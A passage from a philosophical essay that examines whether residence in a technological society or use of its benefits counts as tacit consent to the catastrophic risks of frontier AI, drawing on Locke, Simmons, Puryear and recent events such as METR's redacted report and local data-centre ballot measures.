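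The ship is the hardest part of the pedlar's example to replace. When the pedlar sails from Dover, he gives up the road and also escapes the wool law. If the woman in the house moved to a cabin with a well and a wood stove, she would be in as much danger from AI as before. Winner noticed something similar about television, which people can switch off without escaping its effect on the culture they live in. By Locke's rule that the duty lasts only as long as the enjoyment, the woman's acceptance would end when she moved to the cabin, and developers who went on exposing her to the risk would be doing so without her consent. The argument therefore does not cover the few people who leave, even if it works for everyone who stays.

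Locke's pedlar also got the protection of England's laws in return. In 1992 Philip Frankenfeld proposed a counterpart for people who live with technological hazards, which he called technological citizenship. It would be a state-enforced legal status, with rights and duties, within a defined "technological polity". Laypeople would control whether a hazard entered their environment and how its operators managed it afterwards, and they could check for themselves that it was safe. Frankenfeld wanted to reconcile this with the freedom to innovate, and he described the result as a new social contract.

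People who had that status and chose to stay would be giving much better evidence of acceptance than the residents of Technopolis give now, because they would know who was in charge and would have had a chance to say no. In *Agency and Citizenship in a Technological Society*, Feenberg (2011) lists knowledge, power and an appropriate occasion as the conditions for acting as a citizen. Most people have had very little occasion to act as citizens on frontier AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the safety framework of xAI, Musk's company, a score of 0% for consulting the public or regulators about how much risk is acceptable.

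### Who actually makes the argument

The journalist Sigal Samuel (2024) discusses the claim that "our use is our consent" in *Objection 1*. She says some people take the fact that ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch as proof that the public agrees to what the major AI companies are doing. Samuel calls the claim common but doesn't name anyone who makes it.

She rejects it on several grounds. Many users don't know the downsides of these systems, such as the energy they consume, and others use them only because they are afraid of falling behind at work. She is on X because people in her profession expect it. These doubts about whether the consent is informed and free bear on steps 1 and 2. Her last objection, which bears on step 3, is that even if using a chatbot is consent to the chatbot, it isn't consent to the larger project of building AGI. She argues that people can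 welcome a translation program or AI that predicts the shapes of proteins without wanting a machine that outperforms people at everything.

This last reply is her strongest, though a defender could challenge her examples. The chatbots that people use for grocery lists are general-purpose systems, unlike a translation program, and they come from the same companies that are trying to build AGI. Subscriptions help pay for the next model. Still, buying an airline ticket doesn't mean agreeing to everything the airline will do with the money. The claim Samuel reports also covers only users, so it would leave out the woman in the house.

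The economist Tyler Cowen comes closest to defending the wider argument. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he urges Americans to go ahead with AI and adds, "We already have taken the plunge." He thinks they "designed/tolerated" a decentralised society so that they could do so. This is close to the claim that people who live in a society that allows free invention have accepted its results. But Cowen never mentions consent, and his reasons for building AI, if sound, would apply whether or not anybody had agreed to it. He thinks that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical technology, that the stable period most Americans grew up in is ending anyway, and that AI at least gives them some benefit in return for the disruption.

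It is hard to find anyone who defended the five-step argument in 2025 or 2026. Critics attribute something like it to other people more often than anyone puts it forward. The AI industry does rely on unspoken consent elsewhere. Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* complains that developers still treat consent as implied when they gather writing and other material to train their models, but that concerns copying people's work, not endangering their lives. On the danger itself, published critics usually complain that nobody asked the public. Truthdig says the companies released AI "without our permission or consent" and calls the result a form of tyranny.

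The argument is still worth examining because, if its five steps are sound, nearly everyone has actually agreed, without anyone having to ask them. No other argument offers AI developers this. A vote might go against the developers, an appeal to hypothetical consent leaves people without the final say, and an appeal to the benefits of AI, like Cowen's, doesn't show that anybody has agreed to anything.

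It would also let developers discount what people say when asked. Samuel reports that most Americans tell pollsters they do not want AGI. In a 2026 Pew survey cited by Truthdig, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. A defender could fairly reply that people can worry about a risk they have accepted, as the merchant may worry about the gunpowder and still have agreed to sleep above it. But a person who says she doesn't want AGI built at all is doing more than worrying, and it would be strange to tell her that she had already consented by paying her electricity bill.

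## Whether staying counts as agreeing

Step 1 of the argument, that living in a technological society is a sign of accepting its terms, borrows from an old view about states. According to the residence theory, adults tacitly consent to a state's lawful actions just by continuing to live within its borders, since people who disagreed would have left. Critics say that staying fails three conditions of genuine consent. A person must intend to agree, know that she is agreeing and roughly to what, and do so freely. Puryear argues that residence can meet all three conditions, once we understand them properly. If he is right, step 1 could be true, because the woman in the house stays in her technological society in much the same way as she stays in her country.

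### Intending to agree

Simmons holds that people can consent insincerely, just as they can make promises they mean to break, but that they cannot consent by accident. He calls Locke's suggestion that people can consent unintentionally "a patent absurdity". He also argues that consent theory appeals to people because it protects them from acquiring political duties unknowingly or against their will, and that they would lose this protection if they could consent without meaning to. Most people who live where they grew up have never meant anything by staying, so on Simmons's view they have not consented by doing so.

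Puryear answers with an example from a trip to Barbados, where a sign outside the port terminal read "Entering this facility is deemed valid consent to screening or inspection." He understood the sign and went in to reach the streets of Bridgetown. He wasn't aiming to agree to a search, but if officers had searched him, he could hardly have complained that he had never intended to consent. In later work, Simmons requires only that people intend to communicate consent, so a suspect who tells the police they may search his home consents even if he plans to turn them away at the door. Puryear thinks the port example is a counterexample to this version too, since he wasn't trying to tell the officers anything.

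The disagreement about Barbados is partly about the word "intend", which Puryear uses only for what a person is aiming at. In a looser sense, someone who reads such a sign and walks past it has intentionally agreed to the search, even if he would rather have skipped it.

Puryear's other example is harder for Simmons to accommodate. Adapting a case from the philosopher Michael Huemer, he imagines a host who announces that guests may stay as late as they like, but that anyone who stays past ten consents to a cleaning charge on their credit card. One guest hears this but gets caught up in a conversation and is still there at half past ten, although she had meant to leave earlier. Puryear thinks the host may charge her card, since she knew the rule and nobody kept her there. He concludes that people who consent by not doing something, such as not leaving a country, needn't intend the inaction.

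In *Unintentional Consent*, Edward goes further, using Simmons's example of a board meeting. One member is daydreaming when the chairman announces a new meeting date and asks for objections. His colleagues later tell him that he has to come because he didn't object. Edward doesn't find this absurd. He suggests replacing the intention requirement with a responsibility requirement, under which people consent only if they are responsible for giving the sign. The daydreamer is responsible because he could have paid attention. *Tacit Consent Without Political Obligation* (2010) keeps the intention requirement. It draws on the Roman law idea of a tacit declaration of will and rejects tacit consent as a basis for political duties altogether.

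The forgetful guest and the daydreamer probably are bound, but only because so little is at stake. If the host had announced a charge of $10,000, few people would let him collect it from someone who had lost track of the time. The daydreamer had also joined the board, and Edward points out that a member who joins may deliberately accept a rule that his later silence binds him, whether he means it to or not. Nobody joins a technological society this way. Edward also allows for the view that unintended consent can bind people in some matters but never to a government, because being bound to a government against one's will is so bad. Anyone who takes that view should be at least as reluctant to let unintended consent cover a risk to everybody's life.

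The woman in the house has never meant to accept the risks of AI by staying where she is, but if Puryear is right, that alone doesn't show that she hasn't accepted them. In all his examples, though, someone had said beforehand what people's conduct would mean.

### Knowing what staying means

Puryear claims that most residents ought to know they are consenting to the state, and that this is enough for consent whether or not they do know. Simmons accepts the general principle and gives the example of a man who orders a restaurant meal without realising that he will have to pay. Ordering the meal binds him if he should have known better, but not if he has a good excuse for his confusion.

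The philosopher Harry Beran argued in 1977 that educated adults know three things: that anyone who remains in a state on coming of age accepts full membership in it, that accepting membership of an association with rules creates a duty to obey them, and that the state is such an association. He concluded that those who remain have a duty to obey. In his view, people who never draw this conclusion may be negligent, because they should think about what their new status and rights involve. Simmons replied that ordinary people don't act as if they believed the first claim, since they don't treat coming of age as the moment they joined the state. He found the charge of negligence "ridiculous".

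Puryear partly agrees with Simmons but offers a different argument. Educated adults understand that when they travel abroad they submit to the authority of the local government, even if they have never read its laws. He thinks they can easily infer from this that by staying at home they consent to the authority of their own government, and that it would be irrational to believe the first without the second.

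The step is larger than he suggests. A tourist in Paris knows that French law applies to her and that the police will enforce it. She might think this is because she agreed to it when she came, or just because France makes the law in France. Her denial that she has consented to anything at home is inconsistent only if she holds the first view. She also went through passport control, which gave her at least one moment to think about what she was doing, and most people who stay in their own country never get one.

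They lack what Simmons calls a clear choice situation, in which a person can tell that a given act or omission will count as consent and how to withhold it. The board members are in one. According to Simmons, their silence counts as consent only because they know that the chairman wants their agreement, how to object, and when it will be too late. The sign in Barbados creates the same kind of situation for people walking through a door, which ordinarily would not signify consent. Puryear thinks that residents of a state don't need a sign because they should already know what would be on it.

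For the risks of AI, the most likely candidates for the sign are the public warnings of the people who run the AI companies. But a warning is not a request for agreement. A notice reading "Danger: thin ice" warns skaters about the pond, but it doesn't inform villagers that by living there they have agreed to let somebody thin the ice further. Similarly, an executive who puts the chance of disaster at 20% has told his listeners something important about the danger, but not that he will treat their carrying on as acceptance, or how they could refuse.

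Suppose a company did tell residents, through advertisements, that it would treat anyone who still had mains electricity on 1 January as having accepted the risks of its next model. They would know how the company interpreted their conduct, but they wouldn't be bound, because the company doesn't supply the electricity and has no right to attach conditions to it. The authorities in Barbados could set conditions because they control the port, and the host could because he was speaking about his own house. A legislature would have a better right than a company to post such a notice, since residents already look to it for rules, but it would still have to give them some way of saying no.

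Staying might also suggest something weaker than consent. Simmons distinguishes signs of consent from acts that only suggest a person would consent if asked. His example is a man who explains that only an idiot would refuse to consent to the government. The man would surely consent if asked, but nobody has asked him, and his speech doesn't count as consent. Someone who queues up for every new AI product may be in the same position. His enthusiasm is a good reason to expect his agreement, but it is at most hypothetical consent. We also can't infer from it what the woman in the house would say.

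### Terms that residents cannot read

The knowledge condition also concerns what people are agreeing to. Puryear requires them to know this only "at some level of generality", which helps anyone defending step 1. If a traveller can consent to French law without reading the penal code, perhaps residents can accept the risks of AI without studying the models.

But the traveller could read the code. Similarly, a customer who signs a contract without reading the small print has usually agreed to it, because he could have read it. Puryear's own test is whether a person could reasonably be expected to know something, and nobody can reasonably expect residents to know what a company keeps confidential.

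AI companies keep a good deal confidential, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows. METR evaluates AI systems from outside the companies that build them, and Anthropic gave it access to internal data so that it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

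A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December because MPs needed evidence to judge the risks to their constituents. An ordinary resident can't be blamed for lacking evidence that a parliamentary committee has had to request twice.

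Residents do have some information. They can read in White's letter that, according to METR, Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. They can also read METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled much. Anthropic's reason for the redactions also has some merit, because if the details would help other developers go faster, releasing them could increase the danger that residents want to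 know about.

Even when there is a good reason to withhold evidence, residents still lack the knowledge it would give them. In the example of the volunteers for an experimental drug, nobody knew how large the risk was. Suppose instead that the manufacturer has relevant results but has shown them only to an outside inspector, who reports that the risk looks low so far. The volunteers may sensibly go ahead, but they are now relying on the inspector and should know it. A volunteer who knows the results are being withheld and signs anyway has decided to rely on the inspector, whereas few residents will have heard of METR, let alone decided to rely on it.

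By Puryear's own standard, then, most residents have two excuses. Nobody has told them that staying counts as accepting the risk, and they cannot get some of the evidence they would need to judge that risk. Publishing the evidence would remove only the second excuse.

### The peasant, the sleeper and the locked room

The best-known objection to the residence theory is that most people couldn't leave if they wanted to. In 1748 David Hume described a poor peasant who speaks only his own language and earns just enough to get by, and asked whether anyone could seriously call him free to emigrate. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the ocean and dying. Hume thought we might as well say that this man freely consents to the captain's rule by staying on board.

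Simmons turns Hume's complaint into two further conditions. Silence counts as consent only if dissent is reasonably easy and its consequences for the dissenter aren't too bad. If a chairman asked board members to object by cutting off an arm, or even by doing a perfect back handspring, their silence wouldn't show that they agreed. Emigration often fails these conditions. A state could pay the fares of the poor, but people would still have to leave their homes, families and friends, which Simmons thinks most of them value above everything else. He adds elsewhere that nobody can choose to live in no state at all, and that all states make much the same core demands.

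Puryear replies with an example from Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. A man wakes up in a locked room with somebody he has been longing to see, and he has no wish to leave. Locke says that he stays willingly, although he couldn't get out if he tried. Puryear concludes that staying is voluntary as long as a person wants to stay, whether or not she could go. Simmons concedes something similar about a person who decides to spend the evening at home, not knowing that someone has blocked the doors. On this view, the lack of an alternative undermines consent only when it is the sole reason a person stays.

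The philosopher Michael Otsuka gives the example of someone who climbs a tree to escape a flood. She chooses the tree only because the water is worse, so she acts under duress. Puryear says that most residents of a liberal democracy are not like her, because they find living there attractive in its own right. He guesses that fewer than one in ten people in the United States stay only because they cannot leave, and he grants that those people have not consented by staying.

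This reply to Hume is better than critics usually allow, though it relies on the view that people can act freely without being able to do otherwise, which many philosophers accept and some reject. It also stretches the idea of wanting to stay. Puryear includes people who stay out of "just inertia", and it is odd to say that inertia makes a place attractive. Winner's sleepwalkers, who drifted into dependence on one technology after another, would therefore count as willing residents. Puryear excludes only people whose wants come from something like brainwashing, which bypasses their ability to respond to reasons in a way that patriotic schooling and a liking for hot water do not.

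Even on a stricter reading, most people probably live in a technological society voluntarily. The woman in the house likes her heating and is glad to have the hospital. If somebody offered her the cabin with the well and the wood stove, she would turn it down because she prefers the life she has, not because she feared that leaving would kill her.

### Wanting the society without the risk

Suppose that during the conversation in the locked room, somebody pushes a barrel of gunpowder through a hatch in the wall. The man still prefers being there with his friend to being anywhere else, so by Puryear's standard he is still there voluntarily. But it would be absurd to conclude that he has agreed to the gunpowder just because he wants his friend's company. Similarly, a woman's wish to live in a society with hospitals and electricity doesn't show that she accepts every danger that people in that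 society create.

The Barbados case seems to count against this. Puryear wanted to see Bridgetown and didn't want to be searched, yet he consented to the search. So it can't be enough for the woman to say that she wants the society and not the risk. But the port authorities had told Puryear before he went in that the search was a condition of entry, whereas whoever pushed in the barrel didn't make the risk a condition of anything. Without some such condition, people who knowingly put up with a danger for the sake of something else don't thereby permit it. Someone who walks home at night through a rough part of town, knowing that she might meet a mugger and could have taken a taxi, hasn't given the mugger permission to rob her.

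Puryear claims only that most residents willingly remain, not that they willingly accept the state's authority. What they consent to depends on what they know, or should know, about the meaning of remaining. Consent to the risks of AI would therefore depend entirely on public notice that remaining means accepting those risks, and nobody has given that notice.

The Old Order Amish, Christian communities found mostly in the United States, have come about as close as any large group to leaving technological society without leaving the country. Most of them don't own cars or connect their houses to the electricity grid, and each community decides which new devices its members may use. People become full members only by choosing baptism as adults, so Amish life rests on the sort of express consent that Locke couldn't find for England. They haven't withdrawn entirely, since many use hospitals and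 ride in other people's cars. But if living with modern technology signals acceptance of its dangers, the Amish have done more to avoid giving that signal than most people could, and an AI catastrophe would still reach them.

This problem affects what we can infer about everyone, not only the Amish, so a defender of step 1 can't solve it by making an exception for them. The residence theory treats staying as a sign of agreement because people who disagreed would have had a reason to leave. Locke's pedlar could escape a law he hated by boarding a ship. But someone who hates the risk of AI is no safer without electricity, so that risk gives her no reason to give it up, and she stays along with the people who don't mind.

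Suppose half of a population accepts the risk and half rejects it. Of every 100 people who accept it, 99 go on living with modern technology, and so do 98 of every 100 who reject it. Of the people who stay, 99 in 197, or 50.3%, then accept the risk. Learning that someone stayed therefore raises our estimate of the chance that she accepts the risk only from 50% to 50.3%.

This does not undermine the view that staying is itself the agreement, as silence was at the board meeting, rather than evidence of one. Silence can bind a board member whatever it reveals about his private opinion. But it binds him only because the chairman asked a question, so this version of step 1 needs a clear choice situation even more than the other does.

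The lack of an exit also raises Simmons's worry that a state exploits people's vulnerability if it counts their residence as consent when they have nowhere else to go. Puryear agrees that exploitation invalidates consent. If I find someone in mortal danger and rescue her on condition that she joins my criminal gang, she hasn't joined voluntarily. But Puryear denies that states exploit contented residents, because states aren't making them do anything they don't want to do. That may be true of residence, but it is a much less convincing defense of a developer who exposes people to a danger they don't want and then treats their staying as consent.

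### Residents who stay and say no

Suppose the woman in the house writes to every AI company to say that she does not accept the risk, and then goes on living as before. If her staying is only evidence of agreement, as Davis reads Locke, her letter is stronger evidence that she does not agree, so she has not consented. If staying is itself the act of agreeing, her letter may seem to make no difference.

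If a traveller entered the terminal in Barbados and announced that he consented to nothing, the officers could still reasonably tell him to accept the search or stay outside. They control something he wants, and he would be trying to get it without meeting their condition. But a board member who says "I object" to a new date does not agree to it by staying in his seat, because speaking up was the way to refuse.

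The woman is more like the board member. The AI companies don't control her street or electricity, so she isn't trying to get something from them on terms she has rejected. They also haven't given her a better way to refuse than writing a letter.

Simmons argues that consent is an act, not an attitude. An outlaw may have consented at some time to a government he detests, and detesting it doesn't release him. Simmons is answering the common objection that residence can't be consent because outlaws and spies live in a country too, and it would be ludicrous to think that they consent to its government. He is correct, but his point helps the companies only if they can identify an earlier act by which the woman agreed. Her letter is also an act, a refusal addressed to the people who say that she agreed.

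Even if she had once agreed to a continuing risk to her own body, she could normally change her mind, as a volunteer may leave a drug trial. American law treats consent differently in at least one area. *Personal Jurisdiction's Aberrant Theory of Consent* (2025), a law review article, describes how the Supreme Court has allowed a state to treat a company's registration there as consent to the power of its courts. Such consent can be unintentional and uninformed, and the company cannot revoke it. The article summarizes the doctrine as "Failing to say 'no' at the right time in the right way means 'yes'" and criticizes it for conflicting with what consent means elsewhere. The doctrine concerns a court's authority over those it judges. Even if it is sound there, it would be a strange model for deciding whether a person has agreed to let someone endanger her life.

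Some residents have recently refused together by voting. On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI models. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that voters chose restrictions or bans in every contest but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Piqua and Urbana approved outright bans, while Defiance and three other places banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power. Mahoney (2026) adds in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that 77% of voters rejected data centre development and that citizens, not officials, had started more than half of the measures.

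Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on local grids, and Mahoney writes mainly about utility bills and pollution, so these were not votes about catastrophic risk. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, does mention concern about the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure, but people can dislike the speed of construction without having any view about human extinction. In Harwood, North Dakota, the one exception, voters turned down extra review requirements for industrial developments, but neither they nor the voters of Piqua were deciding whether to accept a global catastrophe.

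The people of Piqua presumably use the internet, and so depend on data centres somewhere, but they had not thereby agreed to have one in their town, and their votes did not come too late. People who live with a technology are evidently still free to refuse particular things that come with it. If they are free to refuse noise and water bills, it is hard to see why they should be less free to refuse a danger to their lives.

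Their refusal also had some effect, at least where the measure was binding. Several of the Illinois measures and one in New Jersey were only advisory. A ban in Piqua can keep the noise and the demand for water out of the town, but it can't protect residents from a model that a company trains in another state. Mahoney describes Black environmental activists' long-standing demand for a meaningful say in whether polluting facilities get built in their communities at all. A town can give its residents that say over a building, but not over the risks of frontier AI.

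### If Puryear is right about states

Even if these doubts about the residence theory are mistaken and most Americans have consented to their government by staying, they have consented, as Puryear states the theory, to the state's lawful actions. Passing a law about AI or granting a licence is an action of the state, but training a model at a private company is not. The residents' consent might give the government the right to permit the training, but nothing in Puryear's defence shows that the permission would also remove their complaint against the company. The villager below the chemical works could accept Puryear's whole defence and still object to the owners.

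His argument gives even less support to the direct route. He argued that residents should know they are consenting because nearly everyone understands that a country has a government and that its laws apply to people who go there. But the idea that a technological society has terms, and that anyone who goes on living in one has accepted them, is not common knowledge. It is a theory that a reasonable person may never have heard of.

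Perhaps governments could make residence a genuine sign of consent by offering people a formal choice between staying and leaving. Simmons considers a proposal of this kind for ordinary political consent. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates describes an Athens where any man who comes of age and dislikes the city's laws may take his property and move to a colony or another country, and where those who stay have agreed to obey. The philosopher Joseph Tussman thought such a choice would be enough, even if emigrating was unpleasant. Simmons is not persuaded, because of what people would have to leave behind, but he agrees that a formal choice would deal with most of the other difficulties.

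A government could try the same with AI. It could explain the risk to every eighteen-year-old, publish the evidence, ask each whether they accept it, and support those who would rather live without modern technology. But it could not offer them a colony beyond the danger. If some said no, the government would have to either restrict AI development for their sake or let developers expose them to the risk without their consent.

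## Whether drawing on technology's benefits counts as agreeing

People can stay in a society without doing anything, but they have to act to use most of what it provides. The woman in the house, for example, applied for her electricity supply and walked into the hospital. Step 2 of the argument treats such acts as a further sign that she accepts the terms of a technological society. The slogan "our use is our consent" expresses the same idea.

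A person can owe something without having agreed to anything. Taking a benefit often leaves her owing something, which is partly why it is appealing to think that drawing on technology's benefits counts as agreeing.

### Consent, fair play and gratitude

Simmons imagines a neighbourhood with polluted tap water, where a majority votes to dig a public well. One resident, Jones, angrily refuses to take part, so the others dig the well and pay for it without him. Then he starts taking water home from it every night. Simmons thinks that Jones now has a duty to do his share, although he hasn't consented to the scheme. Even if he shouted that he would never consent as he filled his bucket, he would still owe his neighbours something for the water.

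In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the principle behind this duty, which others call the principle of fair play. When people restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, those who benefit owe them similar restraint. Klosko (1998), in *Fixed Content of Political Obligations*, says the unfairness is that some people make sacrifices and others profit from them without making any.

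Jones therefore owes money or work. Suppose his neighbours now want to deepen the well with dynamite, which might bring his house down on him. They can't claim that he agreed to the blasting by taking water. His fair share may include some danger. If somebody has to climb down a shaky ladder each spring to clean the well, Jones may have to take a turn. But that danger is necessary for getting the water, and his neighbours face it too. His duty to share it doesn't give them permission to endanger him in other ways.

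Gratitude for benefits is also different from agreement. In *The Speech of the Laws*, an excerpt from Plato's *Crito*, Socrates imagines what the Laws of Athens would say if he escaped from prison to avoid execution. They would remind him that his parents married under them and that they made his father educate him. They would accuse him of three wrongs: disobeying his parents, disobeying those who educated him, and breaking his agreement to obey. So Plato counts the agreement separately from the benefits. Socrates would have had the same birth and schooling even if he had moved to another city when he came of age and never made the agreement.

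The Laws expect Socrates to accept even an unjust death. Locke would not have thought gratitude required this. He says in the *Second Treatise of Government* that a man may owe a benefactor more than he can ever repay without giving that benefactor any right to make laws over him. Even parents, to whom grown children owe the most, may not "dispose as they please of their lives or liberties". Likewise, saving a woman's life does not entitle a surgeon to give her an untested drug without her knowledge.

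It is also doubtful that most suppliers of technology have earned much gratitude. According to Simmons, we owe a benefactor gratitude only if he made some special effort and didn't act out of self-interest. An industrialist who builds new homes for the poor because he wants their old site for a factory has no claim to their thanks, and neither does a company that bills its customers every month. Some AI researchers no doubt do work for the good of humanity, and people may one day owe them thanks for a cure. But Klosko points out that someone who does a favour can't specify how the other person should show gratitude, so the researchers couldn't ask for permission to risk everybody's life in return.

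Simmons thinks that Locke confused consenting with accepting benefits. Using a road doesn't normally express consent, but accepting a benefit may bind people as if they had consented, much as someone who joins a game of baseball has to respect the umpire's decisions. Locke hints at fair play in section 130, where he says it is just for people entering society to give up some liberty, "since the other members of the society do the like". The confusion did little harm to his own argument, because he wanted the pedlar to have a duty to obey the wool law, and fair play can create duties to obey. But an AI developer needs permission to endanger people, which neither fair play nor gratitude provides.

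### Accepting a benefit and merely receiving it

Not everyone who benefits from a scheme has a duty of fair play either. Robert Nozick imagined a man whose 364 adult neighbours set up a public address system and take turns spending a day playing records, reading the news and telling funny stories. The man has sometimes opened his window to listen. Nozick denies that he must give up a day when his turn comes, because people can't thrust benefits on someone and then demand something in return. Simmons agrees that this man has no duty but thinks Jones does, because Jones accepted the water while the listener only received the broadcasts. For Simmons, a person accepts a benefit only if they tried to get it or took it willingly and knowingly.

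The distinction is easy to apply to what Simmons calls "readily available" benefits, which people can avoid without inconvenience. Jones only had to stay at home. It is harder to apply to "open" benefits, which people can avoid only by changing how they live. A woman who asks the police to watch her house while she is away accepts their protection, but everybody in town benefits from ordinary patrols. Simmons thinks people can accept open benefits too, if they know where the benefits come from, don't regard them as forced on them, and think they are worth the burdens that come with them.

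The woman in the house accepted electricity when she applied for it, and if she used a chatbot she would be accepting that too. But suppose her bank uses an AI model to detect fraud. She gets this protection without asking for it and may not know the model exists. So even if everyone has benefited from AI, it doesn't follow that everyone has accepted anything from the people who build it.

Klosko thinks people can owe something for benefits they haven't accepted. Nobody can seek out or avoid national defence, yet residents seem to owe something towards its cost. He argues that merely receiving a public good creates a duty if the good is worth its cost to the recipient, people need it for an acceptable life, and its benefits and burdens are shared fairly. He thinks the category of such goods is probably small, consisting mainly of physical security and basic bodily needs. A developer might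 say that frontier AI belongs in it because a country needs AI for defence, but uses such as help with grocery lists do not. If some military uses did qualify, residents might have to pay taxes for the system, but they would not have agreed to its dangers. Klosko says the duty comes from receiving the good, not from hypothetical consent, and it doesn't depend on actual consent either.

### Who supplies the benefits

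The pedlar's case was simpler because he walked on an English road and the English government made the wool law. The woman gets her electricity from a power company, her roads from public authorities and most of her medical care from people who have never trained a frontier model. Simmons observes that Canadians benefit when Americans uphold the rule of law, but that this doesn't bind them to the political community of the United States. It would be even stranger to say that this benefit bound them to Mexico's. Treating the woman's use of electricity as consent to what AI developers do would be like the Mexican case, because the electricity comes from someone else.

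A defender can reply that technical progress is one connected enterprise, so nobody can use the electricity while disowning the developers. Locke's example of a loaf of bread, in section 43 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, illustrates this connection. Whoever eats the bread depends on the ploughman, the reaper and the baker, but also on the people who broke the oxen, dug the iron, felled the timber for the mill and made the ropes for the ships. Locke thought it would be almost impossible to list them all. The list for a modern hospital would be far longer, and might well include AI developers if the hospital's suppliers use their models to write software.

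The reply shows that the woman may depend on AI more than she realises. But Locke was explaining where the value of bread comes from, and he listed only work that went into making it. If the ropemaker later experiments with gunpowder, those experiments didn't help make the loaf, and the person who ate it hasn't agreed to them. Similarly, a hospital may depend on AI models that already exist, but the care it gave this morning didn't depend on a model that a company will train next year.

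It is also unclear whether such loose connections make the kind of enterprise that fair play requires. Simmons says that a cooperative scheme exists only if people are conscious of cooperating and share a plan or purpose. The ropemaker and the ploughman may never have heard of each other. If technical progress is still a joint enterprise, the woman is a member too, because her work and taxes help sustain it. She could then appeal to fair play herself and ask what restraint the developers are showing for her sake.

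### Benefits that came before the risk

Suppose the woman had a serious operation in 1995. Accepting it can't have been a sign of her attitude to frontier AI, which nobody was building then. Locke's rule that the duty to submit "begins and ends with the enjoyment" would also exclude the operation unless she is still enjoying its benefits.

She is still using electricity, though, and a defender can cite Locke's landowner as a precedent. Over forty years of farming, the landowner would have had to obey many laws that didn't exist when she bought the farm, because she had submitted to a government with the power to make new ones. On the legal route, then, using something old can signify submission to a later law. The direct route has no equivalent, because nobody has the authority to add terms to the use of electricity whenever somebody invents a new danger.

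Residents who inherit technology don't necessarily inherit it on terms that cover future inventions. Locke says in section 73 that heirs who want an estate must take it "on the same terms their ancestors had it". If the woman's grandparents had the house wired in 1930, they accepted the chance of shocks and fires, but not whatever people might one day do with electricity. On Locke's principle, she has the wiring on the same terms, and no one has since gained the right to make them worse.

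### Taking the benefit and declining the risk

Some benefits come with risks. A patient who knowingly takes a medicine that can damage the liver accepts that risk, because she can't have the cure without it and can avoid both by not taking the medicine. If the benefits and risks of frontier AI were linked in this way, step 2 would be much more plausible.

Suppose a company uses a frontier model to discover a cancer drug that human researchers would have taken decades to find. A patient who takes the drug may know that training the model created some risk of catastrophe. But the company risked everyone's life before the drug existed, and she can't undo that by refusing treatment. She is like a hiker who finds that a stranger has lit a fire in a dry forest. If she can't put it out, she may as well warm her hands, and doing so doesn't mean she agreed to his lighting it.

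Other people might prefer to have neither the benefits nor the risk. Simmons describes a tenant called Willie, whose neighbours have organised a scheme to keep the area beautiful. Willie enjoys the result, but he would rather live somewhere ugly than give up his spare time to help. Simmons thinks the neighbours would be wrong to call him a free rider, because Willie doesn't consider the result worth his time and so has only received the benefit, not accepted it. A resident who is pleased that AI catches fraud, but would gladly give that up to be rid of the danger, is in Willie's position. Jones was different because he wanted the water enough to fetch it.

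A defender of tacit consent might instead argue that nearly everyone is better off for living in a technological society. Locke says in section 41 that a king of a large and fruitful territory in America "feeds, lodges, and is clad worse than a day-labourer in England". The comparison relied on second-hand reports and suited settlers who wanted to treat American land as waste. Still, a labourer today has antibiotics and anaesthetics that no king had in Locke's time, so it may seem ungrateful of him to complain about the system that produced them.

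But suppose an English landlord fences off the common where the labourer keeps a cow. The labourer may still eat better than the king, but that doesn't show that he agreed to the fence, or even that it was good for him. To know whether it was good for him, we would have to compare his life with and without the fence. Likewise, to find out whether frontier AI benefits the woman in the house, we would have to compare her life in a technological society that builds it with her life in one that doesn't, not with a medieval peasant's life.

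When Locke connects consent with being better off, he does so to limit what people have agreed to. In section 131 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, he argues that no rational person enters society "with an intention to be worse", and that the government's power therefore can't extend beyond the common good. A defender who treats every gain as evidence of agreement uses Locke's idea to expand the powers Locke meant it to limit.

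### People who receive little

The United Nations agency for digital technologies, ITU (2026), reports that 2 billion people are still offline. In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Few of those who don't use it can have deliberately refused it. In the least developed countries, the median price of a basic mobile data plan is 6.1% of national income per head, about five times the global figure.

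People who are offline may still benefit from technology by riding buses, listening to the radio and taking medicines. But if drawing on these benefits is a sign of accepting technology's risks, people who draw on fewer of them give a weaker sign. Under the principle of fair play, they could also owe less. Simmons suggests that somebody who seldom listened to Nozick's broadcasts might owe an hour at the microphone, while an enthusiast owed a day and a half. Developers can't divide the risk of a global catastrophe in the same way, because a model that killed everyone would also kill people who had received only a hundredth of the benefits.

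Isolated peoples benefit least from technology. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal drive off outsiders, and the Indian government forbids visits. They reportedly make arrowheads from the iron of wrecked ships, so even they have taken something from industrial society. But picking up scrap iron does not plausibly count as accepting the risks of AI, which they have presumably never heard of.

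About a quarter of the world's population is offline, so the islanders are not a rare exception. The number of people who have never used an AI product must be larger still, since it also includes some internet users.

### Models that the public cannot use

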